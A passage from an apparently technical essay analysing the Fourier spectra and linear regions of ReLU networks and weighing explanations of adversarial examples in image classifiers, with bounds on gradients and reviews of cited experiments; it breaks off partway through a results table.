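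A $d$-dimensional cube has exactly $2d$ facets. Gaines and Bi's theorem extends to lower dimensions, where a face of dimension $j$ has on average at most $2j$ facets of its own. By this measure a typical region is no more complicated than a cube, but the recursion is impractical even for a cube. A 784-dimensional cube has $2^{784}\times784!$ chains of faces from the whole cube down to its vertices, or about $10^{2166}$. The cube's transform can be computed more easily as a product of 784 one-dimensional transforms, but an irregular region lacks the symmetry that allows this. Rahaman and colleagues therefore computed Fourier coefficients only for functions of very few inputs and used indirect measurements on MNIST.

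Computing the transform is still manageable along a straight line through input space. Along the line $\mathbf x_0+t\mathbf v$, with $\mathbf v$ of length 1, a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of $t$, and one can find its breakpoints by tracking where units switch on or off. The one-dimensional formula then gives the exact transform of this function away from frequency zero. Its value at frequency $l$ combines the network's content at every $\mathbf k$ for which $\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf v=l$. Each such $\mathbf k$ has length at least $|l|$, so a network that oscillates fast along one line must have high response frequencies. Slow variation along one line doesn't rule them out, because a fast wave that runs almost perpendicular to the line varies slowly along it.

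## What small linear regions add to the spectrum, and what the spectrum says about sensitivity

In this section, frequency again means response frequency. A small linear region's spectrum extends to high frequencies, but the region contributes little at each of them, and the contributions of neighbouring regions can cancel out. How much high-frequency content the network has depends mostly on how sharply the slope changes between regions.

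### Shrinking a shape

Let $aP$ be a copy of a $d$-dimensional shape $P$ with every length $a$ times as long. Substituting $\mathbf x=a\mathbf y$ in the Fourier integral gives

$$\tilde 1_{aP}(\mathbf k)=a^d\,\tilde 1_P(a\mathbf k).$$

Shrinking a region from width 1 to a smaller width $a$ in all $d$ dimensions stretches the Fourier transform of its indicator function, moving content at frequency $k$ to $k/a$. The smaller region's spectrum therefore extends to frequencies of about $1/a$. Its amplitude is lower, because the transform's peak, at frequency zero, equals the region's volume, which is multiplied by $a^d$. In the 784 dimensions of MNIST, halving a region's width doubles the range of frequencies and divides the peak by $2^{784}$.

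The chains of faces in the previous section determine the tail of a region's spectrum, at frequencies $k$ above $1/a$. A chain of $n$ steps ends at a face of dimension $d-n$, whose volume is proportional to $a^{d-n}$, so the chain contributes a term of order $a^{d-n}/k^n$. In almost every direction the chains end at vertices, where $n=d$ and the term is of order $1/k^d$, which doesn't depend on the width $a$. Shrinking a region therefore doesn't change the height of its tail in most directions, but lowers it in directions perpendicular to a facet or an edge.

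### One hat at two widths

The hat function from the previous section has slope $s$, half-width $a$ and height $sa$. Its transform is $2s(1-\cos ka)/k^2$, which peaks at $4s/k^2$ in the tail. The table compares a hat of half-width 1 with two hats of half-width 0.01.

| Hat | Height | Slope | Transform at $k=0$ | First zero | Peaks of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 1 | 1 | $k\approx6.3$ | $4/k^2$ |
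| Narrow, same height | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | $k\approx628$ | $400/k^2$ |
| Narrow, same slope | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | $k\approx628$ | $4/k^2$ |

The size of the tail depends on how much the slope changes at the folds. For given slope changes, the hat's width affects only where the tail begins. A hat 100 times narrower than another of the same height is 100 times as steep, so its tail is 100 times as large. If the two hats had the same slope instead, their tails would be the same size.

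The same comparison holds in most directions when the network has more inputs. In the direction perpendicular to a face, the contribution also depends on the face's area, so a small face needs a very large slope change to contribute as much as a big one.

The contributions of many small folds to the spectrum can still add up. Fifty narrow hats of slope 1, side by side, make a zigzag on the unit interval that never rises above 0.01. At $k=100\pi$ the wave reverses sign from each fold to the next, as the slope changes do, so all the terms in the sum have the same sign. The transform at this frequency is $200/k^2$, fifty times the peak for a single hat. This depends on the positions of the folds, and moving them at random by half their spacing would put many of the terms out of phase. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies were similarly fragile in trained networks. They trained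 a network to reproduce a sum of sine waves, then changed its parameters at random, and the high frequencies in its output were much less robust than the low ones.

They also trained networks to fit a single spike, whose spectrum is equally large at all frequencies, while capping the size of every weight. Raising the cap let networks of the same size fit higher frequencies. Adding layers helped a lot, and widening them helped less. These results fit the formula, since larger weights allow sharper changes in slope and more layers allow more folds. But they are not a clean test of it, because capping the weights also changes how training proceeds.

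### Cuts that add nothing

Suppose we cut the rising side of the wide hat into 100 intervals of width 0.01, so that the sum over regions has 100 terms in place of one. At $k=100\pi$, each interval's indicator has a transform of size $2/k$, or about 0.006, but the sign alternates from one interval to the next, so the total is zero. The transform for the uncut side is also zero at that frequency. The two agree at every other frequency too, because the integral over the whole side is the sum of the integrals over its parts.

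When two regions share a face, the recursion includes that face twice, with outward normals pointing in opposite directions. The two terms partly cancel, leaving a contribution proportional to the difference between the regions' slopes. If the slopes are equal, the face drops out, and if they are nearly equal, it contributes almost nothing. The extra cuts that Lin and colleagues make to turn regions into simplices all cancel in this way. They cite their theorem as showing how very small regions contribute to high frequencies. They are right about which frequencies such a region's content occupies, but the region's size alone doesn't determine how much of that content remains after the cancellation.

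The number of linear regions can be a poor guide to the spectrum, as a network with one hidden layer shows. *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks* (2022) describes the second derivatives of such a network as concentrated on the hyperplanes where its units switch on. The slope changes by the same amount everywhere along a given hyperplane, however many pieces the other units cut it into. The layer of 1,000 units in the previous section therefore has at most 1,000 folds, even though it has roughly $10^{216}$ regions.

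Exact cancellation is the exception in deeper networks. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that, for almost all weights, different activation patterns have different gradients, provided that each pattern has at least one active unit in every layer. The condition is needed because switching off a whole layer makes the output constant, whatever the other units do. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a switched-off layer as a case where several adjacent regions share one linear function.

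Different gradients can still be nearly equal, though, and the theorem puts no lower limit on the gap between them. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the gap between the gradients of adjacent regions as a substitute for the second derivative, which a piecewise linear function lacks at its folds. It finds that the largest gaps occur at boundaries that belong to units in the narrowest layer. To estimate a network's high-frequency tail, one would need to measure these gaps and the areas of the faces, rather than only count regions.

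### Average sensitivity

A wave of amplitude $A$ and frequency $k$ has a maximum slope of $Ak$, but its value never changes by more than $2A$. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) states that high frequency implies that small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output, but this also requires enough amplitude. For example, $0.001\sin(10^6x)$ has a maximum slope of 1,000, but its value never changes by more than 0.002.

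Three classical results account for both frequency and amplitude. All three use the fact that differentiating a function multiplies its transform by the frequency, so the gradient $\nabla f$ has the transform $i\mathbf k\tilde f(\mathbf k)$.

Parseval's theorem equates the integral of a squared function with the integral of its squared transform, up to a factor of $(2\pi)^d$. Applying it to each partial derivative and adding up gives

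$$\int\|\nabla f(\mathbf x)\|^2\,d\mathbf x=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^d}\int\|\mathbf k\|^2\,|\tilde f(\mathbf k)|^2\,d\mathbf k .$$

The right-hand side is the second moment of the spectrum. Dividing both sides by the volume of the input domain turns the left-hand side into the mean squared gradient, as long as the function vanishes outside that domain.

This is an exact equality, so a large second moment means the function is steep somewhere, but a small one doesn't rule out steep places. For the hats, the integral is $2as^2$, which is 2 for the wide hat, 200 for the narrow hat of the same height and 0.02 for the narrow hat of the same slope. The first and last hats have the same maximum slope, but their integrals differ by a factor of 100 because the last hat is 100 times narrower.

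With many inputs, the average becomes almost blind to such places. Consider the function

$$f(\mathbf x)=\max\left(0,\;1-4\max_i|x_i-0.5|\right)$$

on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. It is a pyramid of height 1 standing on a cube of side 0.5, and a ReLU network can compute it. At the uniform grey image the score is 1, and changing any single pixel by 0.25 brings it down to 0. The gradient has length 4 throughout the pyramid, but the pyramid fills only $2^{-784}$ of the space of possible images. The mean squared gradient is therefore about $10^{-235}$.

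An attacker chooses the input, so a network is not protected by steep places being rare. *Approximation Error and Complexity Bounds for ReLU Networks on Low-Regular Function Spaces* (Davis, Geraci and Motamed, 2024) gives a similar warning about approximation error. It bounds the mean squared error of ReLU networks that approximate a given function, and notes that the bound doesn't give the error at any particular point. The average is a further problem for image networks because it covers all combinations of pixel values, nearly all of which look like noise.

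### The largest gradient

Writing the gradient as a sum of waves gives a limit that holds at every input:

$$\|\nabla f(\mathbf x)\|=\left\|\frac{1}{(2\pi)^d}\int i\mathbf k\,\tilde f(\mathbf k)\,e^{i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}\,d\mathbf k\right\|\le\frac{1}{(2\pi)^d}\int\|\mathbf k\|\,|\tilde f(\mathbf k)|\,d\mathbf k .$$

The inequality holds because each wave $e^{i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$ has absolute value 1. Davis and colleagues use the same step to bound the function itself by the integral of $|\tilde f|$.

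The right-hand side is the first moment of the spectrum, here called $C$. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, used it to measure how much a function oscillates. He proved that a network with one hidden layer of $n$ sigmoidal units can approximate the function on a ball of radius $r$ with a mean squared error of at most $(2rC)^2/n$. The first moment also limits sensitivity, because an input change of L2 norm $t$ moves the output by at most $Ct$. For attacks with an L-infinity limit $\varepsilon$, the output moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times the same integral with $\|\mathbf k\|$ replaced by the sum of the $|k_i|$.

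Barron points out that bounded first derivatives are necessary for a finite first moment but not sufficient. A finite first moment also makes the gradient continuous, which excludes every ReLU network with a fold. *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) gives the wide hat as an example of a function that fails a stricter condition, in which the transform is weighted by $1+k^2$. The hat's plain first moment is infinite too, because its integrand falls only as $1/k$ and the total therefore grows with the logarithm of the highest frequency included. The hat's slope never exceeds 1, but counting frequencies up to 1,000 gives a bound of 4.8 on the slope, and counting up to a million gives 9.2.

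Rounding the corners makes the first moment finite, but the bound it gives on the gradient can still be loose. For example, the smooth bump $e^{-\|\mathbf x\|^2/2}$ in 784 dimensions has a first moment of about 28, but its largest gradient is only 0.61. The gradient would reach the bound only if all the waves were steepest at the same point and in the same direction. The waves in the bump point in all directions, so their slopes mostly cancel.

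Barron shows that the first moment is finite if all partial derivatives up to order $s$ are square-integrable, where $s$ is the smallest integer above $1+d/2$. For 784 inputs, $s$ is 394. A network with folds has ordinary derivatives of the first order only, so it does not meet this sufficient condition.

### Functions with no high frequencies

Suppose that $f$ is bandlimited to $K$, meaning that its transform is zero at every frequency longer than $K$, and that $|f|$ never exceeds $M$. Bernstein's inequality then limits the gradient everywhere:

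$$\|\nabla f(\mathbf x)\|\le KM .$$

Pesenson (2025), in *Notes on Bernstein spaces, sampling, Boas interpolation formulas and their extensions*, gives a short proof for one input. On the interval from $-K$ to $K$, the function $i\xi$ is equal to a sum of waves:

$$i\xi=\frac{K}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^n}{(n+\frac12)^2}\,e^{i\pi(n+\frac12)\xi/K}.$$

Multiplying a transform by $i\xi$ differentiates the function, and multiplying it by $e^{i\xi h}$ shifts the function by $h$. Since $\tilde f$ is zero outside the interval, the sum can stand in for $i\xi$ wherever it matters, and

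$$f'(x)=\frac{K}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^n}{(n+\frac12)^2}\,f\!\left(x+\frac{\pi(n+\frac12)}{K}\right).$$

The derivative at a point is thus a weighted sum of values of the function at evenly spaced points. The numbers $1/(n+\frac12)^2$ add up to $\pi^2$, and each value of $f$ is at most $M$, so $|f'(x)|\le KM$. For a function of several inputs, the same bound holds along the line through $\mathbf x$ in the direction of the gradient, because the frequencies along a line are never larger than those in the full space, as the previous section showed.

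The function $M\sin Kx$ reaches the limit, so no smaller constant is possible. According to *On Bernstein's inequality for polynomials* (2019), the constant in Bernstein's own version, for finite sums of sines and cosines, was too large by a factor of two. Landau found the best constant soon afterwards, and Riesz then proved it with a finite formula like the one above. *Erdős's Robust Polynomial Interpolation Problem* (2026) gives a short proof of a weaker version. It extends $f$ to complex inputs, where $|f|$ is at most $Me^{K|y|}$ at a distance $|y|$ from the real line, and applies Cauchy's formula on a circle of radius $1/K$. This gives $|f'|\le eKM$, with $e\approx2.72$.

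For a classifier that decides between two labels by the sign of $f$, let the margin $m$ be the size of $f$ at the input. Flipping the label requires a change of at least $m$ in the score, and the score changes by at most $KM$ per unit of distance. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$\frac{m}{KM}$$

can therefore flip the label. With more than two labels, the same argument applies to the difference between the top score and each of the others.

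Since $m$ can't exceed $M$, the guaranteed distance is at most $1/K$. The common limit of 8/255 on 224 × 224 colour images allows an L2 norm of about 12, so covering it would require $K$ to be below about 1/12 even at the largest possible margin. The score could then complete at most about five oscillations along the line from the all-black image to the all-white one. If the margin is a tenth of the maximum, it could complete only about half an oscillation. A network with higher frequencies may still be robust, but this inequality can't prove it.

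No ReLU network with a fold is bandlimited, but the guarantee extends to networks that are close to a bandlimited function. Suppose that $f$ differs from a bandlimited function $g$ by at most $\eta$ on every possible image, and let $M$ now be the maximum of $|g|$. Moving from one image to another changes the difference between $f$ and $g$ by at most $2\eta$, so the guaranteed distance becomes $(m-2\eta)/(KM)$ whenever $m$ is larger than $2\eta$. A high-frequency remainder therefore reduces the guaranteed distance only slightly if it is far below the margin at every image. A small average isn't enough, because the remainder can still be large at some images, as the pyramid shows.

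### Steep functions that don't oscillate

The linear function $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x$ has a gradient of length $\|\mathbf w\|$ everywhere, yet its only frequency is zero. Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply to it, because a linear function is unbounded over the whole input space. Barron excludes linear functions from his class on the whole space but admits them on any bounded set, because they can be changed outside the set to make the first moment of the spectrum finite.

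The checkerboard classifier from the first section shows what happens when we bound a linear function in this way. Its score $c\cdot x$, the amount of the one-pixel checkerboard $c$ in a 32 × 32 image, lies between $-512$ and $512$. Replace it with

$$512\,\sin\!\left(\frac{c\cdot x}{512}\right).$$

The sine has the same sign as $c\cdot x$ throughout this range, so the new classifier assigns every image the same label as the old one. Its score is bounded by $M=512$ and has a single frequency of length $K=32/512=1/16$. The sine repeats after a distance of about 100, but the space of images is only 32 across in that direction, so the score completes less than a third of an oscillation.

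The gradient is at most $KM=32$, so an image with a score of 10 is safe from perturbations with an L2 norm below about 0.31. A checkerboard of strength 0.01 has almost exactly that norm and flips the label, so the guarantee can hardly be improved. Replacing 512 with a larger number lowers the frequency as far as one likes, but $KM$ stays at 32 and the same perturbation still flips the label. The image is vulnerable because its score is only 2% of $M$. Only an image close to a perfect one-pixel checkerboard would score near $M$, and photographs contain very little of that pattern.

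## The view that unlearned small regions cause adversarial examples

Lin and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linear regions so small that they contain no training images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions. One way to compare the two explanations is to follow the short path from an image to its adversarial version. Frequency in this section means response frequency, except in the last part.

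### The argument from empty regions

Each layer of a ReLU network divides the regions that the earlier layers produced. In Lin and colleagues' example of 1,000 units and 200 inputs, a single layer produces about $10^{216}$ regions. No training set could have points in more than a tiny fraction of them.

Training reduces a network's error on the training examples. The function's values in a region with no training examples don't affect this error, so Lin and colleagues conclude that those values may be arbitrary. Each such region is so small that a random input almost never lands in it, so the average error stays low. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and they argue that there are so many of these regions that almost every image is a small step from one where the network is wrong.

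They also estimate how much the output changes when a step crosses $N$ boundaries:

$$\Delta f\propto N\prod_l \mathbf E\left[|v^{(l)}_{ij}|\right].$$

The product multiplies together the average absolute weight in each layer $l$. Penalising large weights makes the product smaller, but a large $N$ can offset this, and Lin and colleagues expect a practical network to have at least tens of thousands of boundaries within the range of possible images. They think empty regions result from the design of neural networks, so simple retraining can't remove adversarial examples completely, and only a strictly bandlimited network would be free of them.

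Ordinary test images are a problem for this argument. Two different photographs are very unlikely to have the same activation pattern in a large network, so almost every test image lies in a region without a training image. Yet VGG16, the image classifier that Lin and colleagues attacked, assigned the correct label out of 1,000 to 72.5% of their test images, so its outputs in those regions can't be arbitrary.

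Training affects the function even in regions that contain no training images, because all regions share the same weights. In the example with 1,000 units, about 202,000 weights and constants determine the function in all $10^{216}$ regions. The slope in each region is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on, and a unit contributes the same amount in every region where it is on. Any training image that switches a unit on therefore helps to set its contribution in all those regions. In deeper networks, the slope is a sum over paths through units that are on. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the regions' functions are not fully independent.

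Their estimate of $\Delta f$ is also incomplete. Along a straight step of length $t$, the output changes by exactly $t$ times the average slope in that direction. Suppose the slope starts at $s_0$ and the step crosses $N$ evenly spaced boundaries, each of which raises the slope by $c$. Then

$$\Delta f=t\left(s_0+\frac{Nc}{2}\right).$$

The estimate leaves out $s_0$, so it gives zero for a step that crosses no region boundaries. But a linear classifier has no region boundaries and is still easy to fool. The estimate also assumes that the slope changes reinforce one another. If their signs were random, their combined effect would typically grow with $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation relies on $s_0$, so the disagreement with them is about which term matters more.

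### The argument from linearity

Small changes to many pixels add up in a linear classifier, as in the checkerboard example of the first section. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|\mathbf w\|_1$, where the L1 norm $\|\mathbf w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If every weight is $0.02$ or $-0.02$, the L1 norm of the weights is 15.68. For an image with a score of 1, changing each pixel by 0.064, or about 16 brightness steps out of 255, in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it to zero. Changing each pixel by the same amount, but up or down at random, shifts the score by only about 0.036 because most of the contributions cancel. The adversarial change is 28 times as effective, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels.

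The attack gets easier with more pixels. With 150,528 values, as in a 224 × 224 colour image, and weights of the same size, $\varepsilon$ needs to be only 0.00033, less than a tenth of a brightness step. Part of this reduction comes from the longer weight vector, which makes the score steeper. If the weights shrink to keep the vector's length at 0.56, $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.0046, slightly more than one brightness step.

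Goodfellow and colleagues argue that ReLU networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Designers prefer units that behave linearly because they are easier to train, and even units with S-shaped activation functions operate mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore see a tension between making a network easy to train and making it resistant to attack.

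In the 784-pixel example, the step that lowers the score from 1 to 0 has an L2 length of 1.79, and the slope along it is 0.56 throughout. A small region could produce the same drop only if the function were very steep there. If the function were flat around the image and the whole drop took place within a region 0.01 wide, the slope there would have to be 100, nearly 180 times as steep. The gradient at the image would then be zero, so an attacker could not use it to choose a direction.

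FGSM can test the linear explanation because it uses only the gradient at the original image. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, it fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of MNIST digits, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%. (A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so the network is piecewise linear.) Lin and colleagues' attacks on VGG16 also favour the linear explanation. With a limit of 8/255, FGSM found adversarial versions of 3,514 of the 3,626 images that the undefended network had classified correctly. PGD, which recalculates the gradient after every step, found 3,621. The gradient at the original image was therefore enough in about 97% of cases, which would be surprising if slopes further along the path were unrelated to the slope at the image.

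### Separate pockets or a common direction

Goodfellow and colleagues reject the idea that adversarial examples occur only in tiny pockets scattered across input space. They tracked a network's scores as they moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$.

They also trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. If each network behaved arbitrarily in its own unlearned regions, averaging should have removed many of the errors. The combined network still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial digits designed against all twelve and 87.9% of those designed against only one, so the networks evidently share most of their weaknesses.

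Different models also tend to give an adversarial example the same wrong label. On adversarial digits that fooled both a maxout network and a simple linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A network of radial basis units, which respond only near a learned centre, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues take this to suggest that networks learn something close to a common linear classifier. Such agreement doesn't follow from Lin and colleagues' argument, since the boundaries of different networks lie in different places.

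Training with noise tests the empty-region argument more directly, because noisy copies of a training image fall into regions around it that would otherwise be empty. Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added 0.25 to each pixel or subtracted 0.25 from it during training, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. With noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25, the error was 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%. The linear explanation accounts for the difference, because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the harmful direction. Lin and colleagues could reply that random noise reaches only a few of the nearby regions, but they would then need to explain why a single FGSM example per image lowers the error so much more.

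### Inspecting the path

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a network along a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur used it on the lines between test images and their FGSM versions.

Even these short lines crossed many regions, and more than random lines of the same length did. In one comparison with ordinary training, the median ratio of regions crossed was 1.36, although at least a quarter of the short lines crossed no more regions than the random ones. The gradients along the short lines differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. The central assumption of the linear explanation is that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region, which Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude is false.

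This rules out the strict version of the explanation and confirms Lin and colleagues' claim that a small step can cross many boundaries. A looser version is still possible, because the attack depends only on the slope along the step. If the gradient at the image has length 1 and points along the step, adding a perpendicular vector of length 2.5 changes the gradient by 250% but leaves the slope along the step unchanged. An input space with hundreds of dimensions has many perpendicular directions in which the gradient can change this way. The 250% figure covers the whole gradient, so it doesn't show how much the slope along the step varied. FGSM's high success rate suggests that the average slope along the step usually kept its sign.

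### How many regions a line can cross

A straight line can pass through only a tiny fraction of the regions. In a network with one hidden layer, a line crosses each unit's boundary at most once, so in Lin and colleagues' example it can pass through at most 1,001 of the $10^{216}$ regions.

In deeper networks, boundaries bend, so a line may cross the same one repeatedly. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a typical network before training, the average number of regions along a line segment still grows in proportion to the number of units. They also proved that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units. In their experiments, region counts and distances stayed roughly constant during training.

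Their follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounds the average number of regions in a cube of input space. For a network with $N$ units and $n$ inputs, where $N$ is at least $n$, the number per unit of volume is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!},$$

where $T$ is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and on how tightly the added constants cluster. The bound contains no separate term for depth. A deep network therefore has about as many regions as a shallow one with the same number of units, far below the exponential growth with depth that is theoretically possible. The number is still astronomical for image-sized inputs, so "few" in the title doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' total.

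Hanin and Rolnick tested the prediction on a network with three layers of 32 units. Along lines through the all-black image and an MNIST digit, the prediction was about 96 regions, one per unit, and the measured count stayed close to that throughout training. Randomising some of the labels, which forces the network to memorise, raised the count only slightly. They explain that a unit adds many boundaries only if its input crosses the switching threshold many times, which requires either large slopes or carefully coordinated ones. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) overcomes this limit with a special form of pretraining. It notes that gradient descent can't directly optimise the total number of regions.

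Image networks have thousands of regions along a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the regions on lines from an all-black image to a test image and found averages of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 in three CIFAR-10 networks. They were studying a method that attributes a network's decision to individual pixels, which uses the average gradient over each line. About 92, 92 and 223 evenly spaced samples brought them within 5% of the exact answer, excluding lines that needed more than 1,000. One could therefore skip most of the regions with little loss of accuracy.

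That would be surprising if each small region had an arbitrary slope. It fits the partial cancellation between neighbouring regions described in the previous section, and it counts against the view of Lin and colleagues. However, these lines run from a black image to another image, and the network could behave less regularly along an adversarial direction.

### Spectral bias

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves. The waves' frequencies ranged from 5 to 50 cycles between 0 and 1, in steps of 5. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one.

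They derive this order from the decay of the spectrum. Training changes $\tilde f(\mathbf k)$ at a rate equal to the speed at which the weights move times their effect on $\tilde f(\mathbf k)$. The speed is the same for every frequency, but the effect falls as frequency rises, at most one power of $k$ more slowly than $\tilde f$ itself, so errors at high frequencies take longest to correct. High frequencies may also need large weights, which grow only gradually during training.

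For images, Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the labels. They trained the network to tell two kinds of MNIST digit apart, with the target

$$\tau_k(\mathbf x)=\tau_0(\mathbf x)+\beta\sin(k\|\mathbf x\|),$$

where $\tau_0$ is the correct label, 0 or 1, and $\beta$ is the strength of the noise. They then compared the network's output with the correct labels on new digits. Slow noise made the best result during training worse, and stronger noise did more harm. Fast noise hardly affected the best result. The error fell while the network learned the digits and rose again later as it learned the noise.

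A second version of the test replaced the waves with functions that resemble waves of increasing frequency, computed from the training images. The network matched the correct labels after about 200 iterations and learned the high-frequency noise afterwards.

Spectral bias makes it less plausible that a network behaves wildly wherever data are missing, because networks learn fast variation last. It doesn't rule this out, since the networks did eventually learn the fast noise. The linear explanation is compatible with spectral bias, because a function can be steep enough to be fooled without oscillating, like the checkerboard classifier in the first section.

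The picture changes when the data lie on a curve. Rahaman and colleagues placed all their training points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and asked the network to learn waves of up to 200 cycles along it. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves. If $\gamma(z)$ is the point at position $z$ on the curve, a wave with frequency $\mathbf k$ in the plane has the local frequency

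$$l=\gamma'(z)\cdot\mathbf k$$

along the curve. Where the curve moves quickly through the plane, a slow wave in the plane becomes a fast one along the curve. If images also lie on a thin, curved part of input space, a network can separate them finely without high frequencies in the space as a whole.

The same experiments partly support Lin and colleagues. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights both classified the points on a 20-petal flower almost perfectly, but their predictions differed substantially in the rest of the plane, where the data had not determined the function. However, these differences were visible in a plot, so they did not depend on tiny regions.

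A model can have unlearned behaviour even if it has only one linear region. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST and then gave it pure noise, which training had not taught it to handle. Its scores are linear over the whole input space, but it still assigned some digit a probability above one half for 59.8% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 70.8% in those cases.

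### Smooth within classes and sharp between them

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured how fast the predictions of image networks change along straight lines between test images. They recorded the predicted probabilities at points along each line, typically 50 to 100, then took the Fourier transform and calculated the share of content above a fixed frequency. For CIFAR-10, they used 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 pairs from each combination of two classes.

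Across six network designs, the more accurate ones had lower frequencies between images of the same class and higher frequencies between images of different classes. More training data, better data augmentation and self-distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the output of an earlier one with the same design, had the same effect. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap between within-class and between-class frequencies also grew during training, although within-class frequencies fell in some networks and rose in others. In the ResNet50 network, within-class frequencies were higher for classes with more varied images.

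If badly behaved regions lay close to every image, one would expect rough variation within classes as well. The smoothness of the more accurate CIFAR-10 networks is therefore evidence against Lin and colleagues' view, but it is weak evidence. Probabilities change little once one score is far ahead of the others, so they can hide variation in the scores. The direction from one photograph to another is also very different from an adversarial direction. The result neither supports nor undermines the linear explanation, which requires a score to change steeply along one direction but doesn't require it to oscillate.

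Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also extended the noisy-label test to ten classes. They found that networks learned slow noise almost immediately and that wider networks learned fast noise more easily than narrower ones. The fastest wave they tried had a frequency of 0.1, so it repeated every 10 units. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.7. Even the fastest wave completes about a sixth of a cycle over that distance, so the test provides little evidence about variation on the scale of an attack.

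### Fewer boundaries near the data

The best evidence for the small-region view comes from networks that become robust late in training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measured how many boundaries lie close to each image, which they call local complexity. They placed points at a fixed distance from the image, in both directions along several perpendicular axes, and passed them through the network. They then counted the units that were on for some points and off for others.

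During training the count fell, rose, then fell again. In the final phase, boundaries moved away from the training images and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The networks became more robust to PGD in this phase, long after they had learned to classify ordinary images well. Hanin and Rolnick had found roughly constant distances to the nearest boundary, but in their later paper they followed training on MNIST for only 20 passes through the data. Longer training may explain the difference.

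This finding favours Lin and colleagues' view, since robustness increased as the number of nearby boundaries fell. It also conflicts with the slogan that networks are too linear, because these networks became more linear around the data and harder to fool. The explanation behind the slogan is still consistent with the finding if the slope also became smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with hidden layers, unlike a linear classifier, can be nearly constant around each training image and still give different images different labels.

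A large region protects an image only if the slope inside it is small. Let $m$ be the lead of the top score over another score, and let $\mathbf W$ be the slope of that lead within the region. The nearest point at which the two scores would tie is at the L2 distance

$$\frac{m}{\|\mathbf W\|}.$$

A change to the input cannot switch the prediction to the other label if it is shorter than both this distance and the distance to the region's edge. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) trained networks to increase both distances around the training points. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, cite that work as an early link between region size and robustness. They compare the local density of regions with the network's total variation, the size of its slope added up over input space.

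Sensitivity and the density of regions could rise and fall together without one causing the other. Hanin and Rolnick argue that steep functions inside a network tend to cross their units' thresholds more often and so create more boundaries. Steepness would then cause both the sensitivity and the dense regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur faced the same problem with networks that others had trained to resist attacks. The same change in input crossed up to five times fewer regions in these networks than in ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer regions made the networks robust, robustness reduced the number of regions, or something else produced both.

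### Removing the largest activations

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, went beyond correlation by intervening in trained networks. Massive activations are a handful of hidden values that are far larger than the rest and usually hardly depend on the input. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that they push boundaries away from the data. The distance from a hidden vector $\mathbf h$ to the boundary of a unit with weights $\mathbf w$ and constant $b$ is

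$$\frac{|\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h+b|}{\|\mathbf w\|}.$$

Suppose a unit has 100 weights of size 0.1 and no bias, and its inputs are 1 or −1 at random. The input vector is typically a distance of about 1 from the boundary where the unit switches on or off. If one input is 1,000 instead, the distance is about 100, and small changes to the other inputs can't switch the unit on or off. When this happens throughout the network, the network computes a single affine function around the image.

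Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero in three networks, then did the same with an equal number of random activations. The networks were a small image transformer (ViT Tiny), a GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M, a larger language model. The attacks on the language models altered the numerical vectors that represent the text.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by attack | Local complexity |
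|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
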